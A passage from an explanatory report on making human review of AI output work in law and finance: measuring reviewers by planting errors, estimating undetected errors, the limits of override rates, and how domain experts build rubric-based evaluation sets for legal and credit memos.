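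Participants trusted the AI less with the detailed display than with the ordinary one (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of its text. The final versions scored 0.75 with the detailed display and 0.73 with the ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Participants also found the detailed display harder to use. The study measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they caught, so someone who corrected the only wrong number in a draft would have scored close to 1.

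The list of omitted claims may be the most useful part for law and finance, because the usual citation checks miss omissions. The list can only cover documents the software has, so it might reveal a lease note missing from the memo but not a court decision that nobody retrieved.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students were about 15 seconds faster at checking each AI answer to arithmetic and reading questions when the supporting facts were highlighted. The paper also estimates that highlights improve accuracy over right and wrong answers combined. But that average could rise even if people caught fewer of the wrong answers, which are the ones that matter to a reviewer. Earlier research cited in the paper found that poor highlights made people less accurate. If the agent highlights the $240 million of borrowings but not the leases, the analyst may approve the wrong figure more quickly.

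An AI's explanation of its own answer is no substitute for the source. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

Reviewers need to open the source. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure in the brief. These percentages don't carry over to people, but people also can't tell from a plausible figure alone that it comes from the wrong quarter. A bank could ask analysts to type in the amount, unit and period from the filing instead of ticking a box marked "checked", which would take longer but be hard to do without opening the filing.

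### Prompts and checklists

Firms often add questions meant to make reviewers think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people recruited online. The participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed, and the other asked what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. Some participants got both prompts and some got neither.

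People who got the assumptions question accepted faulty work less often than those who got the "what if" question, but none of the prompts was significantly better than having no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half those with no prompt. Because the raw and adjusted results conflict, the study is a poor basis for choosing any of these prompts. The AI-written list of research points in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues didn't help either.

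A checklist may work better if each item requires a specific action, such as "find the lease note and add the total to debt." An analyst can tick off a vaguer item, such as "consider whether the assumptions are reasonable," without checking anything. A firm would still have to test whether reviewers find more errors with the specific checklist.

### Narrow tasks, enough time and the power to refuse

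The reviewer's task has to suit the error the firm wants to catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan can't catch a mistake in the details, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For the $20 million payment, the firm could ask the approver only whether the amount matches the committee's decision and whether the account belongs to the older lender.

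When each reviewer has a narrow task, nobody may be responsible for the whole. A bank that has one person check the figures in a memo and another check the sources also needs someone to look for what the memo leaves out.

Reviewers also need enough time. Under the limit in *Flow-by-Flow*, the number of items multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. Suppose 40 credit memos arrive each week and each needs 90 minutes of review. They need 60 hours in total, but two analysts with 25 hours each can properly check only 33 memos. The bank then has to hire more analysts, delay some memos, or choose openly which seven to leave unchecked. Otherwise the analysts will probably rush all 40. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners were given less time per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and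 those patents were less likely to be valid.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject the work under review. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability methods, distinguishes ceremonial review, in which someone merely signs, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence. It notes that even well-designed oversight depends on whether the organisation will accept the consequences of an override. For example, an analyst should be able to delay a profitable loan without permission from the person who earns a bonus on it.

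Paperwork can also make approval easier than rejection, for example when an analyst has to write a page to reject a memo but only click to accept it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document why they agree as well as why they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

### A second reviewer who works independently

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of extra reviewers, in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, about a third of the gain expected if their mistakes had been independent, which would have brought accuracy to 75.6%.

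These participants had not seen one another's answers, so separation alone doesn't make errors independent. Separation does prevent a second reviewer from copying the first one's errors. The bank could hide the first analyst's comments until the second has finished, and have one analyst start from the memo and the other from the filings. An analyst who starts from the filings is more likely to find the leases.

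### Planting errors to measure a checkpoint

The most direct way to test a review step is to plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewers find. If a bank plants 40 errors in credit memos and its analysts find 26, their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. If they found 260 out of 400, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 60% to 70%.

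Even a perfect score on a small test can leave the true detection rate uncertain. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found all 12 defects planted in programming tasks, but the confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 75.8% to 100%. Comparing two review designs takes far more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75% in the share of errors caught, the bank would need to plant about 330 errors for each design.

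Measuring the conditional detection rate requires planting more errors, because only those that the software misses count. If the software finds 80% of the planted errors, the bank must plant 200 to leave 40 for the analysts.

The test also needs correct memos, so that the bank can see how often analysts question good work. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct every error before a memo reaches the credit committee. The bank should tell analysts that it plants errors, but not when it does so.

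People miss errors more often when errors are rare, so an analyst who finds 80% of the errors in a test where half the memos are faulty may find a smaller share in normal work. Planting one error in every 50 memos would be more realistic, but a test with 40 errors would then need 2,000 memos.

A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows that the choice of errors can affect the detection rate. AI reviewers working without the cited papers found 47.4% of the citation errors planted in machine-learning papers, but only 16.7% of those in astrophysics papers. A knowledgeable reader could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, but only four of the 45 astrophysics errors. With the same mix of errors as in astrophysics, the machine-learning rate would have been 39.6%, so the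 mix explains about a quarter of the gap between the fields. This is a rough estimate because Claude sorted the errors in a single pass.

The best protection against a misleading test is to plant errors modelled on real ones. Liu and colleagues based their types of citation error on court filings, and a bank could use mistakes from its own past memos. Reporting a separate detection rate for each type of error also helps, because an overall rate of 65% could mean that analysts find nearly all the wrong units but almost none of the missing leases. However, a bank can only reuse mistakes that someone noticed, so the test may still leave out the hardest errors.

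### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two independent reviewers can give an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one analyst finds 12 errors in a set of memos, another finds 10, and 8 of the errors are the same. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 errors.

| | Second analyst found it | Second analyst missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst found it | 8 | 4 |
| First analyst missed it | 2 | 1 (estimated) |

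The second analyst found ten errors, including eight of the first analyst's 12, or two-thirds. If the second analyst found two-thirds of all errors, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two analysts found 14 different errors between them, so an estimated one remains. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

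With such small numbers, a single error can noticeably change the estimate. If the analysts had found only seven of the same errors, the estimated total would be about 17, of which they would have found 15.

The calculation assumes that one analyst's finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the memos also omit five risks that neither analyst knows about. The true total is then 20, but the estimate is still 15, so the bank believes that one error remains when there are six.

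Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a blind spot of this kind in AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Comparing the systems' findings would not have revealed those seven. The study didn't test people, who may have different blind spots.

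The estimate can also be too high. If a lawyer looks mainly at the contract and an accountant mainly at the figures, they will have few findings in common even if each has found almost everything in their own area. If each has ten findings and they share only one, the estimate would be 100 errors. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm that each finding is an error.

A firm can use both methods together by planting a few omissions in the memos that both analysts review. If neither analyst finds them, the firm knows not to trust a low estimate of the remaining errors.

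### Why override rates and approval times can mislead

Override rates and approval times are easier to collect than detection rates, since most review software records them automatically. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But if 1% of items are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 items.

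*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate isn't proof of good review either. Suppose 5% of the agent's memos are wrong. One analyst could reject exactly those memos, while another rejects the same number of good ones and approves every bad one, and both would have an override rate of 5%. Green describes a similar problem in US courts, where judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. The evidence he cites suggests that these overrides mostly made decisions worse, and that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

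Approval times are also weak evidence of careful review. Four seconds is too short to read a 40-page memo, so a very short time is good evidence that nobody checked it. But a long time could mean the reviewer was reading carefully, confused or on the phone. Click records are ambiguous too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recorded more clicks with their detailed display but could not tell whether people were checking evidence or struggling with the software.

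It is more useful to record when each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies track whether a person reviewed each output and whether defects were found during review, after it, or after the output went into use. If the bank's analysts catch 30 errors in review and 10 more are found later, review caught at most 75% of the errors, and less if others are still undiscovered.

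### When review makes a bad system look safe

Green objects more broadly that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or reject. It also lets leaders and software vendors take credit when a system works and blame the operator when it fails.

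He gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how such blame arises. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, and this protects the system's reputation.

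Her best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that started the accident, but newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error.

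Reviewers in law and finance sometimes deserve the blame. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have read the cases at a bar association library, so holding him responsible was fair. The manager who gave final approval for the Revlon payment was more like the plant's operators, because the on-screen warning didn't show how much money would leave the bank. A junior analyst given ten minutes to review a 40-page memo would be in a similar position. Before blaming reviewers, a firm should ask whether they had the information, time and authority to stop the error.

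Green's argument is also stronger for government than for a private firm that pays for its own mistakes. A bank that loses $20 million has a reason to fix its agent whether or not someone signed off on the loan. But a firm has less reason to do so when someone else bears the loss, such as a client who loses a lease or a customer who is wrongly refused credit.

### Testing review before relying on it

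Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, not that they should remove the human. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test this in the laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after adopting the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm.

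A bank could apply the same rule to its own checkpoints and use the cost rule for review to set a pass mark. In the loan-summary example, once software has cut the error rate to 1%, a review that costs about $170 can prevent at most $200 of losses. The review is worth its cost only if analysts find at least 85% of the remaining errors, so analysts who find 65% would fail. For payments, where 0.5% contain an error that costs $1 million, finding 3.4% of the errors would justify the same $170 review.

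Passing this test doesn't make the process safe. With a detection rate of 65%, more than a third of the wrong payments still go out, at an average cost of $1,750 per payment. The bank has to decide separately whether it can accept that loss. If it can't, it needs to improve the agent, add a different kind of check or stop using the agent for payments. A test of reviewers can't answer this part of Green's argument. He adds that even perfect review would not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended.

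The rule also has practical limits. Few small law firms could plant hundreds of errors, although a bar association could run a shared test for them. Reviewers may also be more careful when they know about a test. According to *LAAF*, most independent evaluations of oversight so far have taken place under simulated conditions. Courts already require lawyers to review their briefs, so lawyers can't put off the review until someone has tested their method, but a firm can put off using AI for that kind of brief.

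Despite these limits, testing a review step before relying on it is a better rule than simply requiring a human in the loop. Even a rough test can show that the step catches almost no errors.

### When juniors no longer write first drafts

A review step that passes its test may still get worse over the years. Senior lawyers and analysts learned to recognise mistakes partly by writing first drafts and having someone correct them. If AI writes the drafts, juniors will review work they have never done themselves. A junior analyst who has never calculated debt from a company's filings may not know that leases can be hidden in the notes.

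This fear is plausible, but no experiment seems to have followed junior lawyers or analysts long enough to measure the effect. John and colleagues also leave the question of whether professional experience reduces automation bias to future research.

In the cancer-diagnosis experiment, participants who had AI help only during training were right 71.0% of the time when they later worked without it, compared with 67.8% for those who never had AI. This is some evidence that AI can help people learn a task as well as do it for them. But one experiment can't replace evidence from years of practice, and a junior who only approves finished drafts may learn much less than someone in a training phase.

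*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise the task without AI, and that their employer measure how many planted errors they find unaided. Suppose a junior analyst handles 100 credit memos a year and writes ten of them without AI. If each of those takes six extra hours, the practice adds 60 hours a year. If the agent drafts the same ten memos separately, comparing the two versions can reveal a risk or a lease that one of them left out, which partly makes up for the extra time.

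## How do domain experts build an evaluation set?

Planting errors tests the people who review an AI system's work. To test the system itself, a firm needs an evaluation set, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Scoring legal and credit memos usually requires a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or another AI model applies to one answer at a time. Engineers can build the software that runs the test, but lawyers, credit officers and analysts have to decide what the test includes.

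### What engineers tend to miss

Exam questions are convenient for testing a legal research tool because they are easy to collect and have known answers, but they can make the tool look better than it is. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese law with exam-style questions and questions that real people had asked. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest overall score, got 81.6% on the exam questions and 72.8% on the real ones. Most of the other strong models also scored higher on the exam questions.

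Engineers may also not know what a competent answer has to include. An answer about the shop owner's late notice could state New York law correctly and still not mention that the landlord never sent the reminder, which a property lawyer would look for first.

A credit officer would reject a credit memo with 19 correct figures out of 20 if the wrong figure was a debt total that left out leases, while an engineer may score the same memo as 95% right.

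Finally, professionals often accept several right answers to a question, although software is easiest to write when there is only one. One lawyer might begin the shop owner's brief with the missing reminder, and another with the loss of a valuable lease. Analysts can calculate revenue for the last twelve months in more than one valid way. Experts can also tell when a difference is unacceptable. Many analysts leave leases out of debt, but at this bank that would give a ratio of 4.0 instead of 5.0, which is wrong.

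### Who does what

The work divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Domain experts | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Decide which work matters and which rare cases to add | Extract past requests, and remove duplicates and client details |
| Read failed answers | Name what went wrong | Run several systems and save each step of their work |
| Write criteria | State what an answer must contain or avoid | Check that a grader can apply each criterion to the answer alone |
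| Set weights | Decide how serious each error is and which ones disqualify an answer | Program the scoring |
| Settle disagreements | Score the same answers separately, then discuss the differences | Find the criteria on which experts differ most |
| Hold back a private portion | Check that both portions cover the same kinds of work | Restrict access and log each use |
| Add errors from live review | Decide which errors deserve a new task | Collect the errors that reviewers caught and the ones that escaped |
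| Retire old tasks | Report changes in law, accounting standards and firm policy | Date every task and find the ones affected |

### Choosing the tasks

A random sample of past work shows the tasks a system will usually handle, but it contains few rare cases. If 1% of a bank's credit memos concern a borrower close to default, a random sample of 100 memos could easily include none. The bank could instead combine 80 ordinary memos with 20 about such borrowers.

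It should then report the two groups separately. Suppose an agent scores 90% on the ordinary memos and 40% on the others. The plain average over all the test memos is 80%, and the average weighted by how common each type is in practice is 89.5%. Neither number shows that the agent does badly on the memos where a mistake may do the most harm.

Few real requests are usable as they stand. The *LexRubric* team selected 622 questions from more than 50,000 that users had asked, then added 250 exam-style ones. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set that the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China built with experts from more than 40 organisations. For its report-writing tasks, the team collected 6,376 requests typed into research tools at financial institutions and picked about 100 by hand. It added 100 tasks based on published research reports and 18 that experts designed.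 At least three experts reviewed each of these 218 candidates, and the public set includes 40 of them.

Many of the requests were vague, such as "How can banks conduct digital operations in internet finance?" The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turn them into detailed assignments with background, conditions and a report format. This makes answers easier to compare, but the evaluation no longer tests whether a system can detect that a client left out an important fact, which is part of the job. A firm should keep some requests as people wrote them and give credit for asking the right follow-up question.

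Another approach is to ask professionals to write the tasks. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals on behalf of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. The legal contributors had law degrees. Those in finance had a master's degree, a CFA charter (a professional qualification) or at least six years of experience. They wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, based on questions that they or their clients would really ask. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several exchanges, in which the user adds facts or clarifies the question. This method avoids using confidential files, but people probably remember unusual cases better than routine ones.

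### Reading failed answers

Experts should examine the mistakes current systems make before writing any criteria. The most systematic published example is *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), from Rogo, a company with its own financial-research agent. Its 928 tasks come from 52 authors, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors. Each author tried a question on Rogo's agent and other leading AI systems, then recorded how the systems failed.

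The reviewers accepted questions that systems got wrong for lack of expertise or method. One involved valuing Ford's car business without Ford Credit, its lending arm. They rejected questions that were hard only because they required repeating a simple lookup for many companies.

The name an expert gives a failure should help someone fix it. An engineer learns little from "wrong debt figure." "Left leases out of debt" suggests the agent needs the bank's definition of debt, while "never opened the note on leases" suggests a problem with the agent's search.

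A rubric needs a broader basis than past failures. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, distinguishes between criteria drawn from earlier failures and criteria based on professional standards, such as statutes or financial guidelines. Experts can turn a professional standard into a criterion before any system has violated it, such as a lawyer's duty to tell the court about binding decisions against the client.

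### Writing criteria that a second expert could apply

Two credit officers are much more likely to disagree about whether a memo "analyses debt properly" than about whether it "gives total debt as $300 million". PRBench, BigFinanceBench and LexRubric follow similar rules for writing criteria. Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer, covers one point, and contains everything the grader needs to apply it.

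These rules are hard to follow consistently. One sample finance criterion from Akyürek and colleagues gives ten points to an answer only if it lists all four steps for dealing with a cash shortage. An answer with three of the steps gets no points, the same as an answer with none. With a separate criterion for each step, the two answers would have received different scores.

Wang and colleagues allowed for different methods by asking authors to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in any perfect answer. This was a thought experiment to make authors consider whether a step was necessary or just their own habit. A firm can be stricter in its own evaluation set, because it can require its staff, and therefore its AI, to use the firm's method.

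BigFinanceBench also excluded questions on which experts could reasonably reach different final answers. That makes scoring fairer, but it rules out questions such as whether to make an exception for a borrower. A rubric can handle these by testing the reasoning instead of the conclusion. For the manufacturer's loan, a criterion could accept either a refusal or a proposed exception, as long as the memo states the loan breaks the bank's limit.

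Experts also need to treat similar situations alike across tasks. Otherwise, one lawyer may give points for a warning about missing facts while another ignores it. The LexRubric experts first agreed on standards for eight recurring issues, including urgent procedures, missing information and legal uncertainty. They then wrote general criteria based on these standards and specific criteria for each question.

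### Weighting by consequence

The PRBench experts first chose one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level. Critically important criteria are worth 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7, and slightly important ones 1 to 3. Negative criteria use the same ranges with a minus sign. Choosing the level first is meant to make the weights more consistent.

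An answer's score is

*score = (points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative ones) / (total of all positive points)*

LexRubric uses the same formula. BigFinanceBench has only positive weights, from 1 to 10, so an error lowers an answer's score only if it causes the answer to miss a criterion. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a more recent set of finance questions, gives each negative criterion a severity and a penalty.

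PRBench defines a critically detrimental error as one that makes an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical". But the formula deducts at most ten points for it, which an answer can make up elsewhere. A firm that wants such an error to decide the result has to add a separate rule.

### A legal rubric

This rubric is for the question of whether the shop owner can still renew the lease. As before, the cases are invented.

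| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Points out that the landlord never sent the reminder the lease requires | +10 |
| Says that New York courts can excuse a late notice when the tenant would otherwise forfeit a valuable lease | +10 |
| Says that the court in *Hale v. Irwin* refused to excuse a three-week delay | +8 |
| Asks how much the owner has spent on improving the shop | +7 |
| Advises the owner to keep paying rent while the dispute continues | +5 |
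| Cites a decision that does not exist | −10, disqualifying |

The criterion on *Hale* covers the omitted decision that all four automated checks missed earlier. A grader can catch this omission because an expert has already done the research and knows what the answer should contain.

Suppose one answer meets all five positive criteria but cites the non-existent *Arden v. Pell*. It scores (40 − 10) / 40 = 75%. Another answer cites only real cases but leaves out the question about improvements and the advice on rent, so it scores 28 / 40 = 70%. The answer with the fabricated citation scores higher, but it fails under the disqualification rule, while the other answer can pass.

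### A financial rubric

The second rubric is for the manufacturer's credit memo. The bank counts leases as debt and limits debt to 4.5 times EBITDA.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives borrowings as $240 million | +6 |
| Gives EBITDA for the last twelve months as $60 million | +8 |
| Says that one customer buys 40% of the company's output | +8 |
| Says that this customer's contract ends next spring | +8 |
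| Gives the ratio of debt to EBITDA as 5.0 | +10 |
| Says that the loan is within the bank's limit | −10, disqualifying |

An agent that leaves out the leases calculates a ratio of 4.0 and reports that the loan is within the limit. If it gets everything else right, it earns 30 of the 40 positive points, or 75%. The penalty lowers its score to 50%, which still makes the memo look half right, but the disqualification rule makes it fail.

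Experts should disqualify an answer only for errors that would make the work unusable or dangerous. If any mistake disqualifies an answer, almost every answer fails and the test can't distinguish a careless system from a good one.

It makes sense to report the average score and the share of disqualified answers separately, because a system that averages 82% with six disqualified answers in 100 may be a worse choice than one that averages 78% with one in 100. The share of disqualified answers is also a better estimate of the error rate in the cost rule for human review, provided the bank corrects for the rare cases it added.

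### Settling disagreements between experts

Two experts can test a draft rubric by using it to score the same ten answers independently. If their scores differ because the wording is vague, they can rewrite the criterion. If one of them missed a fact, they can correct the score. If both views are defensible, they should accept both answers or drop the criterion. A third expert can decide the remaining cases, and writing down the reasons will keep the next pair from repeating the argument.

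In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task. Independent experts then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed with 93.9% of them. At that rate, about 1,180 of the 19,356 criteria are disputed, or roughly one per task. The figure doesn't show whether the rubrics are complete, because the experts judged only criteria that someone else had written. A reviewer who reads five sensible criteria for the lease question may not notice that the rubric lacks a sixth about the missing reminder.

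For each LexRubric question, several experts wrote criteria independently, and the team combined the lists. This is a better way to find missing criteria, since one expert may think of something the others forgot, but it costs more. Each question went through three rounds with three different experts, who each received $44 to $74 per question. The total was about $154,000 for 872 questions, of which 649 made it into the final set.

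The team removed some questions because they did not separate good answers from bad ones. To find them, it ran a large, a medium and a small model from the same family and looked for questions on which the larger models did not score higher. The team repaired faulty rubrics with the help of an AI-assisted process, and experts confirmed every change. Comparing models this way finds badly written criteria, but it may also remove good questions that all three models fail for the same reason.

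For BigFinanceBench, a second finance expert verified each answer and rubric, and the task's author made revisions until the two agreed. The surviving records show substantive comments or edits for 748 of the 928 tasks, so the reviewers did more than approve the tasks. But there were only 12 reviewers, and one of them checked more than a quarter of the tasks, so that person's habits probably shaped the whole set.

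The ICBCBench team gave an AI model part of the work. Financial experts drafted a rubric for each report, and GPT-5.4 improved its structure, divided broad criteria into smaller ones and clarified the scoring. At least three more experts then reviewed the result before the organisers finalised it. Each rubric has 100 points, usually spread over 12 to 16 narrow criteria. Using a model for the wording saves expert time, but reviewers have to check that a clearer sentence still means what the first expert intended. (*FinAutoRubric* (2026) goes further and has software write the rubrics.)

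### Keeping part of the set private

A system may do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the questions, possibly by accident. The firm's own engineers can cause a similar problem if they keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 100 tasks. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the engineers only some of the tasks and having someone outside the team run the rest, perhaps only before a purchase or a major update.

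BigFinanceBench released 50 tasks and withheld the other 878. PRBench published all 1,100 tasks but kept a separate private set to look for signs that later models had trained on the public one. ICBCBench has 120 public tasks and 60 private ones.

Comparing public and private scores can show whether a model has seen the public questions only if the two portions are equally hard and large enough. On ICBCBench's factual questions in English, the OpenClaw agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 37.5% on the public portion and 85% on the private one. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 25% to 5%. Li and colleagues attribute such changes to differences in content and difficulty and to the private portion's smaller size. Judging by the scores, the private portion probably has only 20 such questions, so a single answer changes the result by five percentage points. Claude's fall is therefore weak evidence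 that it had seen the public questions.

A firm can reduce this problem by grouping its tasks by type and difficulty, then randomly splitting each group between the two portions.

### Adding new errors and retiring old tasks

Live review is a good source of new tasks. If an analyst finds that the agent counted a lease twice, an expert can turn the memo into a task with a criterion that checks for that mistake. Errors found only after review are even more useful, because they show what both the agent and the reviewers missed.

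But if a firm adds only failures, its evaluation set will fill up with the tasks its current system does worst, and the average score may fall even as the system improves. The firm should also add some work that went well and keep a fixed core of tasks for comparisons over time.

Experts have to remove or correct tasks when the right answer changes. If a New York court overruled *Hale v. Irwin*, graders using the legal rubric would reward answers for citing bad law. If the bank stopped counting leases as debt, the correct ratio would be 4.0, and graders using the old rubric would reject correct memos.

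Every task should state a date, and its record should list the laws, accounting standards, policies and data that the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues required task writers to specify a point in time and banned phrases such as "the latest quarter". But one of their printed examples uses "last year" in a question about whether the software company Dayforce overstated its adjusted earnings. The rubric requires 2024 figures, so a system answering in 2026 could reasonably use 2025 figures and lose points.

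### What the published scores show

These are the best published results for the four sets. All of them use AI models as graders.

| Evaluation set | Tasks | Criteria | Best overall score | Date | Where models do worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 51% in finance, 50% in law | November 2025 | Accuracy, showing how they reached an answer, and diligence |
| LexRubric | 649 | 12,337 | 75.2% | June 2026 | Legal accuracy, completeness, and ethics and safety |
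| BigFinanceBench | 928 | 15,656 | 58.8% | June 2026 | Finding the right inputs and definitions |
| ICBCBench, public portion | 120 | Usually 12 to 16 per report | 58.7% in English, 63.4% in Chinese | April 2026 | Factual questions with checkable answers |

The scores can't be compared across sets because the tasks and scoring rules differ. All are at least several months old, and newer models would probably do better. PRBench's results are the oldest, and versions of GPT-5 scored highest on it. On the half of its tasks where the tested models scored lowest, the best scores were 39% in finance and 37% in law.

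Models tend to do better on presentation than on substance. On LexRubric, Kimi K2.6 scored 92.7% for clarity and structure but 68.5% for legal accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% and 37.8%. Scores for ethics and safety, which include avoiding misleading or overconfident advice, varied much more, from 22.0% for GLM-5 to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the strong general models. On the 117 questions where every model scored below 75%, the best model scored only 51.3%.

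ICBCBench shows the same gap between report scores and factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 research agent had the best score for reports in English, 71.8%, but answered only 37.5% of the factual questions correctly. Grok 3's research agent scored 56.4% for its reports and 10% on the factual questions. A well-written report is therefore poor evidence that the system can find the right figure.

The expert rubric counts for 80% of a report's score, and citations and source quality count for 10% each. The published results include citation and source scores for only three systems. For the others, the total is just 80% of the rubric score, so they appear to have received zero for the rest. On the expert rubric alone, OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 82.2% in English, ahead of the o3 agent's 78.6%. Anyone choosing a system from this ranking therefore needs the separate scores as well as the total.

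BigFinanceBench offers the most detail on where financial work goes wrong, because its rubrics cover the steps as well as the answer. In one task, an analyst has to predict the growth of an online learning company's subscription revenue. The final answer, 1.74%, is worth ten points, about a third of the total. The other points are for finding the starting revenue and the customer retention rate, and for the calculations in between.

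Across the ten models tested, the rubric score was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share of correct final answers. Every model got less than 45% of the final answers right. A bank that looked only at the rubric score would therefore overestimate how often it could use the result.

The steps also show that many failures happen before the arithmetic. Once they had all the right inputs and definitions, most models calculated about equally well. The stronger models did better mainly because they found all of them more often. This matches the *FinDeepIndicator* results and is another reason for analysts to check the inputs rather than the sums.

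The best model also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost identical rubric scores on BigFinanceBench, but each did best on about a third of the tasks. A bank that mostly needs help with company valuations should compare models on valuation tasks rather than choose the one with the highest overall score.

### Limits

BigFinanceBench includes only questions that Rogo's agent and at least one other leading system had got wrong. This makes it good for comparing strong systems but useless for estimating an everyday error rate, so a score of 58.8% doesn't mean that an agent fails at 41% of an analyst's normal work. Wang and colleagues say that the set does not reflect how often analysts do each type of work. Most of the questions are about US-listed companies, and the agents could not ask for clarification or use the commercial databases that many analysts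 rely on.

Recruited experts may not be the right experts. A law degree qualified someone to write legal tasks for PRBench, although contributors worked only on topics that matched their expertise. A lawyer who has never handled a commercial lease in New York could write a sensible rubric for the shop owner's question without knowing about *Hale v. Irwin*. Experts writing tasks for a fee also don't have to face the client or the credit committee. A firm can use its own senior staff, but they have less time and may write rubrics that reward the way they have always worked.

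Publishing an evaluation set lets outsiders check it, but it also gives AI developers the questions and rubrics. Anyone can download PRBench's 1,100 public tasks with their criteria, and LexRubric's data is public too. A high score from a model released much later would need confirmation on private tasks. Private tasks are not completely safe either, because the firm has to send them to the developer's servers to test most commercial models. The contract should say whether the developer may keep them or use them for training.

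The biggest limit of a public set for a particular firm is that it reflects someone else's standards. Many analysts define debt without leases, so a ratio of 4.0 could earn full marks under a public rubric even though this bank considers it a disqualifying error. LexRubric tests Chinese law, so its scores don't show how well a model handles a New York lease. A firm can use public sets to narrow a list of ten systems to three, but it needs tasks from its own work to choose among those three.

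Building an evaluation set can be expensive. LexRubric cost about $177 per question that experts worked on, or $237 per question in the final set. Senior lawyers and bankers in New York would cost far more. If three of them each spent two hours on every task at $300 an hour, a set of 100 tasks would cost $180,000. A small firm could start with 20 or 30 tasks based on its most costly past mistakes. That is too few to measure an error rate precisely, but it may be enough to rule out a system that repeatedly leaves leases out when calculating debt.

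## How far do experts agree, and can an automated grader replace them?

Lawyers and bankers can't score thousands of answers by hand for every new AI system, so most large evaluation sets use an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers against a rubric. Developers usually defend a grader by showing that it agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. The strength of this evidence depends on how they measure agreement and which errors the grader misses.

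### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two credit officers judge the same 100 criteria:

| | Second officer passes | Second officer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First officer passes | 60 | 10 |
| First officer fails | 10 | 20 |

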